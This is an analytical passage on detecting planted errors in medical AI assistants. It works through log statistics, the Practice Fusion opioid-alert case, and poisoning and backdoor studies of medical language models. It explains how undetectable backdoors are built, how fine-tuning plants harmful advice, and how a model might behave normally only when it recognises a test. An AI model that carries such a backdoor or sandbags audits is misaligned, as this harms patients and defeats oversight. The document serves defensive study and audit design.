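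Most combinations in an answer log have less than one expected error a month, too few for a bell curve to describe the counts well. *Thresholding the higher criticism test statistics for optimality in a heterogeneous setting* (2023) cites studies relevant to this problem, on sparse counts and on comparing two large frequency tables. The theory also assumes independent tests, but kidney disease, old age and the use of many drugs are topics that involve some of the same patients. A hospital would have to measure the chance variation by shuffling patients between topics while keeping each patient's answers together.

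### The Practice Fusion alerts

The first step of the argument assumes that harm comes from answers a grader would call faulty, but the preference example has no such answers. A real case shows how much a company can achieve with advice that looks like ordinary good practice.

Practice Fusion gave doctors free software for patient records and earned part of its income from drug companies, which paid for alerts that appeared on the screen while a doctor was seeing a patient. According to the Department of Justice's January 2020 statement, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company solicited nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer for an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The manufacturer's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. In a court document, the Department of Justice names Purdue Pharma, which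 makes OxyContin, as the company that paid.

The alert prompted doctors to assess the patient's pain and then listed possible treatments, including opioids, with no discussion of whether each was medically appropriate. Asking about pain is hard to object to, and doctors made the final decision. VTDigger, a Vermont news site, reports that the alerts ran from July 2016 to April 2019 and appeared during nearly 230 million patient visits. They stopped only when prosecutors told the company that criminal charges were coming.

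In the criminal case, the company admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which quotes its internal emails. Staff had estimated that the alert would bring the manufacturer 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. One employee told colleagues to leave the expected return out of the written proposal and explain it in person. The proposal also included a scientific study, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

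If the estimate was right, the alert gained one patient for about every 83,000 times it appeared. Neither a doctor nor someone reviewing a few thousand alerts could have noticed that. The estimate came from a sales team, so the true effect may have been quite different. RACmonitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company* reports that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who didn't. That is weak evidence of the effect's size, because the alerts were meant for patients in pain, whose doctors would prescribe more opioids anyway.

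A comparison with earlier prescribing could have missed the alert's effect. Purdue wanted the alert because doctors were becoming more cautious and average doses were falling. If the alert had slowed that fall, prescribing would still have been lower than before, and a chart set to detect increases would not have flagged it. To find the effect, an analyst would have needed to compare practices that had the alert with similar practices using different software over the same months.

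At least some of the data for such an analysis existed. Practice Fusion planned to use its own records to "track and measure" how many patients started on extended-release opioids, and it promised the manufacturer quarterly figures. The argument from volume was right in that the company itself expected the shift to be measurable. But the people who held the records profited from the shift. The alerts became public through a government investigation, and the Department of Justice statement doesn't mention any statistical alarm.

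A language model could give the same kind of advice in a less visible form. Practice Fusion's alert was a fixed text that anyone could have checked against the opioid guideline that US health authorities published in March 2016. An assistant words each answer differently, so there might be no single sentence to object to. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented case in which a planted error makes a radiology model overlook early lung cancers, mainly in certain groups of patients. The missed cancers resemble disparities that already exist in health care, so they raise no immediate alarm, and researchers find the cause only years later.

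### A backdoor that no questioning can find

Hospitals that can't analyse a log may rely on test questions instead. Test questions have a mathematical limit, which people sometimes take as proof that searching for planted errors is hopeless.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a client who orders a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, from a dishonest supplier. The supplier wants a backdoor, a way to change the output for any input by altering the input slightly. The paper proves that, for every training procedure, the supplier can build a backdoored classifier that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from an honestly trained one by submitting inputs and reading outputs.

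In this theorem, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n, the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the secret key. It fails to distinguish the two models if the difference between its chances of raising the alarm for each shrinks faster than one divided by any power of n. The theorem also assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

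The proof uses digital signatures, which are codes that show a message came from its stated sender. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. On all other inputs, the two models give identical answers. In a simpler version of the construction, the chance that a given input activates the backdoor by accident is 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 100, that is less than one in 10³⁰, so asking more questions would not help to detect the backdoor.

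The same feature keeps the theorem from covering the dosing example. If ordinary inputs activated the backdoor at any appreciable rate, a tester could find it by submitting ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues state that backdoored inputs "must have vanishing density" in the data. One additional excessive dose per 250 answers about kidney patients is far too frequent to meet that condition. If the trigger is a second drug that some of these patients take, questions about real patients will mention it.

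The theorem would apply only if somebody inserted a secret code into 20 patients' records every month, and those records would then be in the log. A hospital that had noticed the excessive doses could reword each record and ask the model again. The dose would return to normal, because almost any change to a record makes its signature invalid. The proof concerns testers who have never seen an activated input.

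This result also applies only to testers who can't look inside the model. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that someone who inspects this kind of model might recognise the backdoor. They prove a stronger result, in which even full access to the model's weights doesn't reveal the backdoor, but only for certain simple networks with one hidden layer and randomly chosen features. They don't prove this for large language models.

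An attacker who can only corrupt training data has less power than the dishonest supplier. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted this way can't be both effective and impossible to work out. If training on labelled examples teaches the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by repeating that training. In experiments with four language models, either both sides could learn a rule or neither could.

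The proof assumes that the defender has the model's internal numbers and a representative set of labelled triggers, which most hospitals lack. Abtahi and colleagues cite studies in which 100 to 500 corrupted examples were enough to plant an error. At 20 extra excessive doses a month, a hospital would need between five months and two years to collect that many examples, and it wouldn't know which of its 30 monthly cases the planted error had caused. The result concerns reconstructing a trigger once examples are available, and has little bearing on detecting that a trigger exists.

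### Tests that look like tests

If a model can distinguish a test from real use, it can hide a planted error without cryptography by not making the error during the test. Exam questions and short vignettes look different from a hospital's records, and an audit may come from a separate account.

The Department of Justice made a similar accusation against the software company Practice Fusion in a civil case. It alleged that the company misled the certifying body about a feature for exporting patient data, which was required for official certification, and disabled access to the feature after obtaining the certificate. The case ended in a settlement, with no finding of liability on this point.

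If a model recognises half of the test questions and behaves normally on them, the measured shift is half its true size, so the test needs about four times as many questions to detect it. If the model recognises 90%, the test needs about 100 times as many.

The best protection is to take audit questions from real traffic, including the patient's record. To check whether this works, the hospital can repeat the month's 5,000 questions about kidney patients through the audit account and compare each new answer with the original. If the original answers contain 30 excessive doses and the new ones only 10, the model probably treats the two accounts differently. Even if no question produced an excessive dose both times, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.002.

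A small audit can still miss a rare trigger. If 20 of 100,000 questions contain it, a random sample of 3,000 questions has a 55% chance of containing none of them. The sample would need about 15,000 questions to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

### Answers missing from the log

The log may be incomplete. Random gaps only reduce the power of a test, but gaps that coincide with the errors can hide them completely. In the dosing example, the 20 extra excessive doses are 0.02% of the month's answers. If exactly those were missing, the log would be 99.98% complete and would show nothing unusual. A record can also be present but useless, for example if it contains the recommended dose but not the kidney values the assistant received.

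A hospital can reduce this risk by recording each question on its own computers before it goes to the supplier and each answer when it comes back, then checking that the numbers of questions and answers match exactly. It can also compare this log with pharmacy records. Even a few prescriptions that doctors attribute to the assistant but that have no matching answer in the log deserve attention. This is one of the cheaper precautions, but it would have helped little in Practice Fusion's case, where the software company held the records.

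### Choosing at random what to check

A supplier who knows that a hospital checks the same five topics every month has reason to keep errors out of those five. Suppose the answers fall into 20 equal groups by topic, one of which is faulty, and clinicians can grade only one group a month, or 5,000 of 100,000 answers. If they always grade the same group, they will never find a fault in another one. If they pick a group at random each month, they have a 46% chance of reaching the faulty one within a year. Not repeating groups raises this to 60% but makes the last groups predictable.

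The hospital should make the draw after the month's answers are logged and can no longer be changed, but before anyone has seen the error counts. Picking a group because its count looks high would bring back the false alarms that come from searching many combinations. The supplier also shouldn't learn the result straight away, because it would reveal which topics had just been checked.

Answers that look normal when grouped by drug and age may look different when grouped by hour, ward, insurer or record length. Each additional grouping is another test, so checking all of them requires a very strict threshold. Checking a random selection of groupings, without announcing which, is a reasonable compromise between checking every grouping and always checking the same one.

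None of this helps against an error spread evenly over all answers.

### Comparing independently built models

An attacker who controls one model may have no influence over another. Abtahi and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals give the same cases to several models and have clinicians investigate when the answers disagree. For medication advice, they suggest using models from different companies as well as specialised medical models. For radiology, they also include earlier versions of the same model, which could reveal a change over time.

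They label all of these configurations as unvalidated and haven't assessed the cost, so the benefit has to be estimated. A single second model is a rather poor check on rare errors because it also makes grading errors. It might, for example, object to 80% of the excessive doses and 5% of the sound ones.

Two additional models work considerably better than one if their mistakes are independent. Both would then flag 64% of the excessive doses but only 0.25% of the sound ones. In the dosing example, the number of doses flagged by both would rise from about 19 a month to 32, an increase of 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.9 for one model, and about 60% of the flags would be correct. Independence is doubtful, however, because both models may well make mistakes on the same complicated patients, and much of the gain would then disappear.

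The comparison is more useful for the preference example, because it supplies a baseline that doesn't depend on the assistant's own past. Suppose the assistant recommends drug A to 860 of 2,000 patients, a second model recommends it to 800 of the same patients, and they disagree about 400. Then the assistant alone recommends drug A to 230 patients and the second model alone recommends it to 170, a split for which McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.003. This shows that the models differ, but not which is biased, and two honest models could easily differ by three percentage points. With five models, the hospital could at least see whether its assistant differs from the rest.

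Comparing models' answers does not reveal an error the models share, and they may share inherited errors. Even products from different companies may run on the same underlying model, so a hospital should ask which model a second product uses before paying for it as a check on the first. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that one compromised supplier could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once and that finding the cause would take more than a year, though they call such figures projections rather than documented incidents.

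Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy laws in the United States and the European Union can also restrict the comparison of records across patients and institutions, which an analyst needs to find a thinly spread error. The problem seems manageable for simple pooling, because hospitals could share the number of answers and errors in each topic without sharing records. Sending complete records to three more companies is harder to justify.

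### What happens to the patients

Outcome data, such as hospital admissions and deaths, don't depend on the supplier's log or on anyone's judgment of an answer. Investigators could estimate the number of Harold Shipman's victims from death certificates, even though he had falsified medical records.

Outcomes, though, are a very insensitive measure of a rare dosing error. Suppose one in 20 of the excessive doses caused by the error leads to an admission for bleeding, and the 5,000 kidney patients usually have 25 such admissions a month. The error adds one admission a month, but the monthly count typically varies by five through chance alone. A test would need about 16 years of data to reach 80% power. Combining data from 100 hospitals would cut this to about two months if nothing else changed admissions by 4%, but other factors usually do.

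Pharmacy records are a better compromise because they are closer to the model's answer than hospital admissions are, and someone other than the model's supplier keeps them. Every recommendation of drug A that a doctor follows appears in them, so a national authority could compare hospitals that use the assistant with hospitals that don't, before and after its introduction. The records would also show how many of the 30 excessive doses a doctor or pharmacist corrected before the patient took anything.

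## Experiments with errors planted in medical models

Since at least 2024, researchers have planted errors in medical language models to see which checks would find them. Unlike hospital staff, the researchers know what the error is and which answers contain it.

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment by Alber, Yang and colleagues, who replaced 0.001% of a popular collection of training text, or one token in 100,000, with medical misinformation. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) stayed the same. The number of answers needed to detect this increase depends on whether 4.8% means percentage points or a relative increase. If the initial rate were 20%, for example, detecting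 a rise to 24.8% with 80% power would take about 1,200 answers per group, and detecting a rise to 21% would take more than 20,000.

The team also built a screen that checks a model's statements against a knowledge graph. NYU Langone, where the researchers work, reports that it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. According to the review, about 80% of the screen's flags were correct, but that share depends on how much of the tested content was harmful. If half was harmful, the screen wrongly flagged more than a fifth of the sound content, and at the dosing example's error rate of 0.22%, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. If only a tenth was harmful, about 8% of its flags would be correct at that error rate. The screen would also pass every recommendation of drug A in the preference example.

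Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, altered individual facts in models that had already been trained. By changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, they could make it treat insulin as a remedy for low blood sugar. They tested the method on 1,025 false statements. The models also repeated the false statements when the researchers rephrased the question or asked a related one. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not change. It is an average over a large amount of text, so a single false fact hardly affects it.

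Han and colleagues suggest comparing a hash of the model's weights, a short code calculated from all of them, with the hash of the official version. This would reveal an alteration of any size, even a single changed fact, without anyone having to question the model. But the hospital needs access to the weights, and legitimate updates also change the hash. An official version that was faulty from the start would pass. Han and colleagues have not tested the idea on a large scale in practice, and all their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

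In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on harmful answers. GPT-4o then recommended dangerous drug combinations for 60.2% of patients, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning on sound answers. The rate at which it recommended vaccination fell from 99.5% to 20.4%.

These effects grew with the share of harmful examples, and for two types of scan they levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were harmful. This is compatible with Alber's result with 0.001%, because Alber's team measured a modest rise in harmful answers, whereas Yang and colleagues reversed most of a model's answers on a topic. The two teams also intervened at different stages of training.

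### Why benchmark scores hardly move

MedQA, a common benchmark of medical exam questions, has 1,273 test questions. For a model that answers 80% of them correctly, the standard error of the score is 1.1 percentage points. A fault that affects 1% of the questions, or about 13, can lower the score by at most one point. If the model would have answered ten of those 13 correctly without the fault, the score drops by 0.8 points. A tester who treated the scores with and without the fault as independent would detect this drop less than 10% of the time.

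The faults in the two invented examples are far smaller. If a benchmark of 1,273 questions had the same mix of patients as the hospital's log, the dosing fault would change 0.02% of the answers, or a quarter of one question. The preference fault wouldn't lower the score.

Yang and colleagues measured how much larger faults affect benchmark scores. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sound and harmful answers for three tasks and tested each version on three benchmarks:

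| Planted fault | MedQA: sound / harmful | MedMCQA: sound / harmful | PubMedQA: sound / harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discouraging vaccination | 81.9% / 78.9% | 73.6% / 69.9% | 64.3% / 62.3% |
| Dangerous drug combinations | 80.8% / 80.2% | 73.1% / 71.7% | 67.7% / 61.2% |
| Unnecessary tests | 80.2% / 81.5% | 72.4% / 72.7% | 61.6% / 64.3% |

The paper concludes that the scores are similar, which is true of most of the nine comparisons. But the drops of 3.7 points on MedMCQA and 6.5 points on PubMedQA are both more than three standard errors, and they remain significant after correction for nine tests.

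A hospital could hardly have used this comparison, because it has no fault-free copy of its assistant. The three models trained on sound answers scored between 61.6% and 67.7% on PubMedQA, so a score of 61.2% would not have looked suspicious by itself. These faults also changed most of the answers on their topic, and a fault that changes one answer in 250 would affect the score much less.

A paired comparison, which checks the two versions question by question, is more sensitive, but most updates change many answers. If ten correct answers became wrong, and another 65 changed from right to wrong and 65 from wrong to right, the net loss of ten would be less than one standard deviation of the change expected by chance.

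Yang and colleagues also looked for signs of harmful training in the weights that fine-tuning had added to the models. The largest of these weights were bigger after training on harmful answers than after training on sound ones. They compared models whose training examples were 0%, 50% and 100% harmful, so it is uncertain whether the difference would be visible if only 1% of the examples were harmful.

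### Three demographic biases in 163 models

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained model organisms, which are models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it. They fine-tuned many copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three biases that depend on a trigger in the patient's description. Regardless of the clinical evidence, the first bias made the model diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, the second made it choose aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third made it choose low doses for Asian patients.

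They tested every copy on 50 multiple-choice questions with the trigger and 50 without it. The rates after training in this table are averages for one training method, before the researchers discarded the copies in which the bias was too weak or appeared without its trigger:

| Bias | Original model: with / without trigger | After training: with / without trigger | Required: with / without trigger | Copies accepted |
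|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women: rheumatoid arthritis | 4% / 2% | 86% / 2% | at least 75% / at most 5% | 59 of 162 |
| Young patients: aggressive treatment | 30% / 23% | 63% / 34% | at least 60% / at most 30% | 43 of 279 |
| Asian patients: low dose | 26% / 24% | 65% / 26% | at least 60% / at most 30% | 61 of 162 |

The rates without a trigger are well above zero for two of the biases because the aggressive treatment or the low dose is sometimes the right answer.

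Wang and colleagues then had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, audit all 163 accepted copies. They told the auditor that the medical model it was examining might be biased, but not which bias to look for. The auditor started with ten of the copy's answers. The main text describes the bias as present in these answers, but the appendix lists three questions with the trigger, two with the patient's group swapped, and five ordinary medical questions. The researchers chose the three sets so that the copy was about equally accurate on each, because otherwise the auditor could have found the bias just by looking at what the wrong answers had in common.

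The auditor could then write its own cases and put them to the model for up to 15 turns, though it used only 3.4 on average. It then described the bias it suspected, and another language model scored the description from 1 to 5. The auditor was best at identifying the racial bias, then the gender bias, then the age bias, even though it spent the most turns on age and the fewest on race.

The order matches how often the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. Among the biased answers, the reasoning used the patient's race in 79% of cases, sex in 44% and age in 9%. For example, one model chose the lowest dose for a 35-year-old Asian man because "genetic differences may affect the metabolism". The correlation between a model's rate of such mentions and the auditor's success was 0.79.

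The written reasoning probably helped give the bias away, but the three biases also differ in other ways that could produce the same correlation. Exam questions seldom state a patient's race, so the researchers had to add it, whereas nearly every case gives an age. An auditor may therefore notice race more readily. The researchers also trained the models only on answers, and someone who wanted to hide a bias could try to remove signs of it from the reasoning too.

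An analyst can detect the bias by counting answers, even if the model never mentions it. Every accepted copy with the age bias chose aggressive treatment for at least 60% of young patients and at most 30% of the others. A test with two groups of about 40 answers each would have 80% power to detect a difference that large. The same calculation holds for the racial bias, which was the hardest for the auditor to identify.

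Counting has its own difficulties, though, because someone has to decide which treatments are aggressive and when a patient's age justifies them.

The auditor could also use three tools that access the model's internal state. All three improved the auditor's scores for the racial bias. For the age bias, a tool that pushes the model's internal state towards honesty lowered the average score by 0.21. In one case, it made the model mention lithium, a drug the patient was not taking. The auditor then pursued a false theory about lithium and bipolar disorder and never tested the effect of the patient's age.

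The results don't provide a false alarm rate, because all 163 models were biased. An auditor that always reported a bias would have been right each time that one existed, though it would still have had to describe it. The starting observations were also unusually informative. In the dosing example, ten random answers from the log have only a 2% chance of including an excessive dose. Even among kidney patients, a reader would need about 500 answers to find three excessive doses.

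How researchers plant a fault also affects what they can learn from it. Depending on the bias and the training method, the biased copies kept on average between 71% and nearly 100% of the original model's accuracy on general medical questions. Benchmark scores would reveal the most damaged copies even if nobody looked for a bias. Wang and colleagues argue that this damage also predicts how much an audit will find. Their evidence is mixed, because only nine of 90 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple tests, five positive and four negative.

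### Reading the internal state

Some researchers who had worked with Han on altering facts in models later tried to detect manipulation from a model's internal state. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) manipulated the documents given to the model, not the model itself. The model, Gemma 3 27B, either summarised the findings in a discharge letter or recommended a drug for high blood pressure. One manipulation made it omit findings, and the other made it favour the drug nifedipine. The researchers tried two versions of each manipulation on the same 50 letters.

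A second model, called a verbalizer, translated the numbers inside Gemma into text. During the verbalizer's training, another model had to reconstruct the numbers from this text alone, which rewarded descriptions that contained real information. A separate model then judged whether the verbalizer's text and, separately, Gemma's answer showed signs of manipulation. It never saw the discharge letter.

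| Input | Flagged from the internal state | Flagged from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted findings, first version | 49 of 50 (98%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |
| Omitted findings, second version | 45 of 50 (90%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Nifedipine, first version | 39 of 50 (78%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Nifedipine, second version | 7 of 50 (14%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| No manipulation, summaries | 1 of 50 (2%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
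| No manipulation, drug recommendations | 1 of 50 (2%) | 2 of 50 (4%) |

On 19 medical images, the judge also flagged more of the manipulated cases from the internal state (79% to 95%) than from the answers (21% to 53%).

For omissions, this is good evidence that the internal state contains information missing from the answer. But the 4% makes the answers look harder to check than they are, because the judge did not have the discharge letter. In one example, the manipulated summary left out a kidney cancer, which a reader could not know from the summary alone but would see at once in the letter. Hauke and colleagues withheld the letter so that the manipulation could not affect the judge as well. That makes sense when the judge is a language model, but it is no reason to withhold the letter from a doctor.

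Two physicians graded 234 of the answers under the same restriction and agreed with the automated judge about 82% of the time. Hauke and colleagues consider the judge reliable but conservative, but this agreement is weaker than it sounds. They report that about 11% of the verdicts in the sample were positive. If the judge flagged answers at that rate, a reader who never flagged anything would have agreed with it 89% of the time. On the images with the drug manipulation, the physicians flagged an average of 87% and 74% of answers for the two versions, close to the 95% and 79% from the internal state.

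The results for omissions also held in a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, where the judge used the model's internal state to flag 98% and 100% of the manipulated cases. It flagged only 12% of cases with the better-hidden drug recommendation, the same rate as without manipulation.

A hospital would also need access to the model's internal numbers, which an API normally doesn't provide, and would have to run the verbalizer to write a description for every token of the answer. The judge's instructions listed the types of manipulation in the study, so the judge may perform worse on unfamiliar types. Hauke and colleagues have not tested the method against someone trying to evade it.

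### Counting the drug

The second version of the manipulation was the hardest to detect from Gemma's internal state, but it is the easiest to detect by counting recommendations. Gemma recommended nifedipine in all 50 answers with this version and in none without manipulation. Hauke and colleagues report these numbers to show that the manipulation worked, but they don't consider using them to detect it.

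The 50 letters form 50 pairs, all of which changed in the same direction. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 2 in 10¹⁵. Even an analyst who didn't know which drug to look for, and so tested 1,000 drugs with a Bonferroni correction, would have needed only 16 of the 50 pairs.

The count works so well because every input in one group was manipulated and none in the other. Suppose instead that a hospital's assistant gives 2,000 answers a month about blood pressure drugs, and only 1% of the inputs are manipulated. If each of those 20 leads to a recommendation of nifedipine, the result depends on how often the assistant usually recommends it:

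| Usual share of nifedipine | Usual count | Count with 1% manipulated | Standard deviations above usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 22 | 14 |
| 1% | 20 | 40 | 4.4 |
| 6% | 120 | 139 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 800 | 812 | 0.5 |

The study doesn't show which row applies. By the rule of three, zero recommendations in 50 answers are compatible with a usual rate of up to 6%, and at that rate a single month of data would probably not be enough to detect the manipulation. In the last row, the drug is usually recommended as often as drug A in the preference example, and the manipulation can't be distinguished from ordinary variation.

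The internal state is no substitute at this prevalence. If the judge flags 14% of the manipulated answers and 2% of the others, it will flag about three of the 20 manipulated answers and 40 sound ones, which is practically the same total as in a month without manipulation. If the 20 errors were omissions instead, it would catch nearly all of them, and about a third of its flags would be correct. These figures are rough, because the 2% comes from one false flag in 50 answers, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 10%.

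Grouping the answers by document source could make the count useful again. If 6% of answers usually recommended nifedipine, and all 20 manipulated inputs came from one clinic with 100 answers, about 25 of that clinic's answers, rather than 6, would recommend it.

### Faults smaller than any of these

The planted faults were much larger than those in the invented examples:

| Fault | Rate without the fault | Rate with the fault | Extra answers per 1,000 |
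|---|---|---|---|
| Nifedipine, second version (Hauke and colleagues) | 0% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Dangerous drug combinations, GPT-4o (Yang and colleagues) | 0.5% | 60.2% | 597 |
| Low doses for Asian patients (Wang and colleagues) | 26% | 65% | about 390 |
| Preference example | 40% | 43% | 30 |
| Dosing example | 0.2% | 0.6% | 4 |

The practical reason for this is that researchers have to confirm that a fault is present before they can test whether anyone finds it. Wang and colleagues could do that with 50 questions per condition, but a model with the dosing error would recommend an excessive dose in only 0.3 of 50 answers on average. Confirming that error would take about 3,900 correctly graded answers per group, roughly as many as detecting it.

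The experiments also used tidier questions than those a hospital assistant receives. Wang and colleagues worked with multiple-choice questions and, for the gender bias, sometimes added rheumatoid arthritis to the options. Hauke and colleagues used real patient records, as did Yang and colleagues, but both groups chose the tasks. Their tests did not include doctors asking about the same patient several times, a mix of patients that changes from month to month, or a new guideline that changes the right answer. Any of these could hide a small fault or look like one.

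A hospital could test how well it detects such errors without exposing any patient to a faulty answer. It could copy last month's log, raise the dose in 20 answers about kidney patients, and give the copy to an analyst who doesn't know which topic was altered. Repeating this with different topics and fewer altered answers would show how many planted errors it takes to identify the right topic with the hospital's grader and statistics. Including unaltered copies would show how often these methods produce false alarms.
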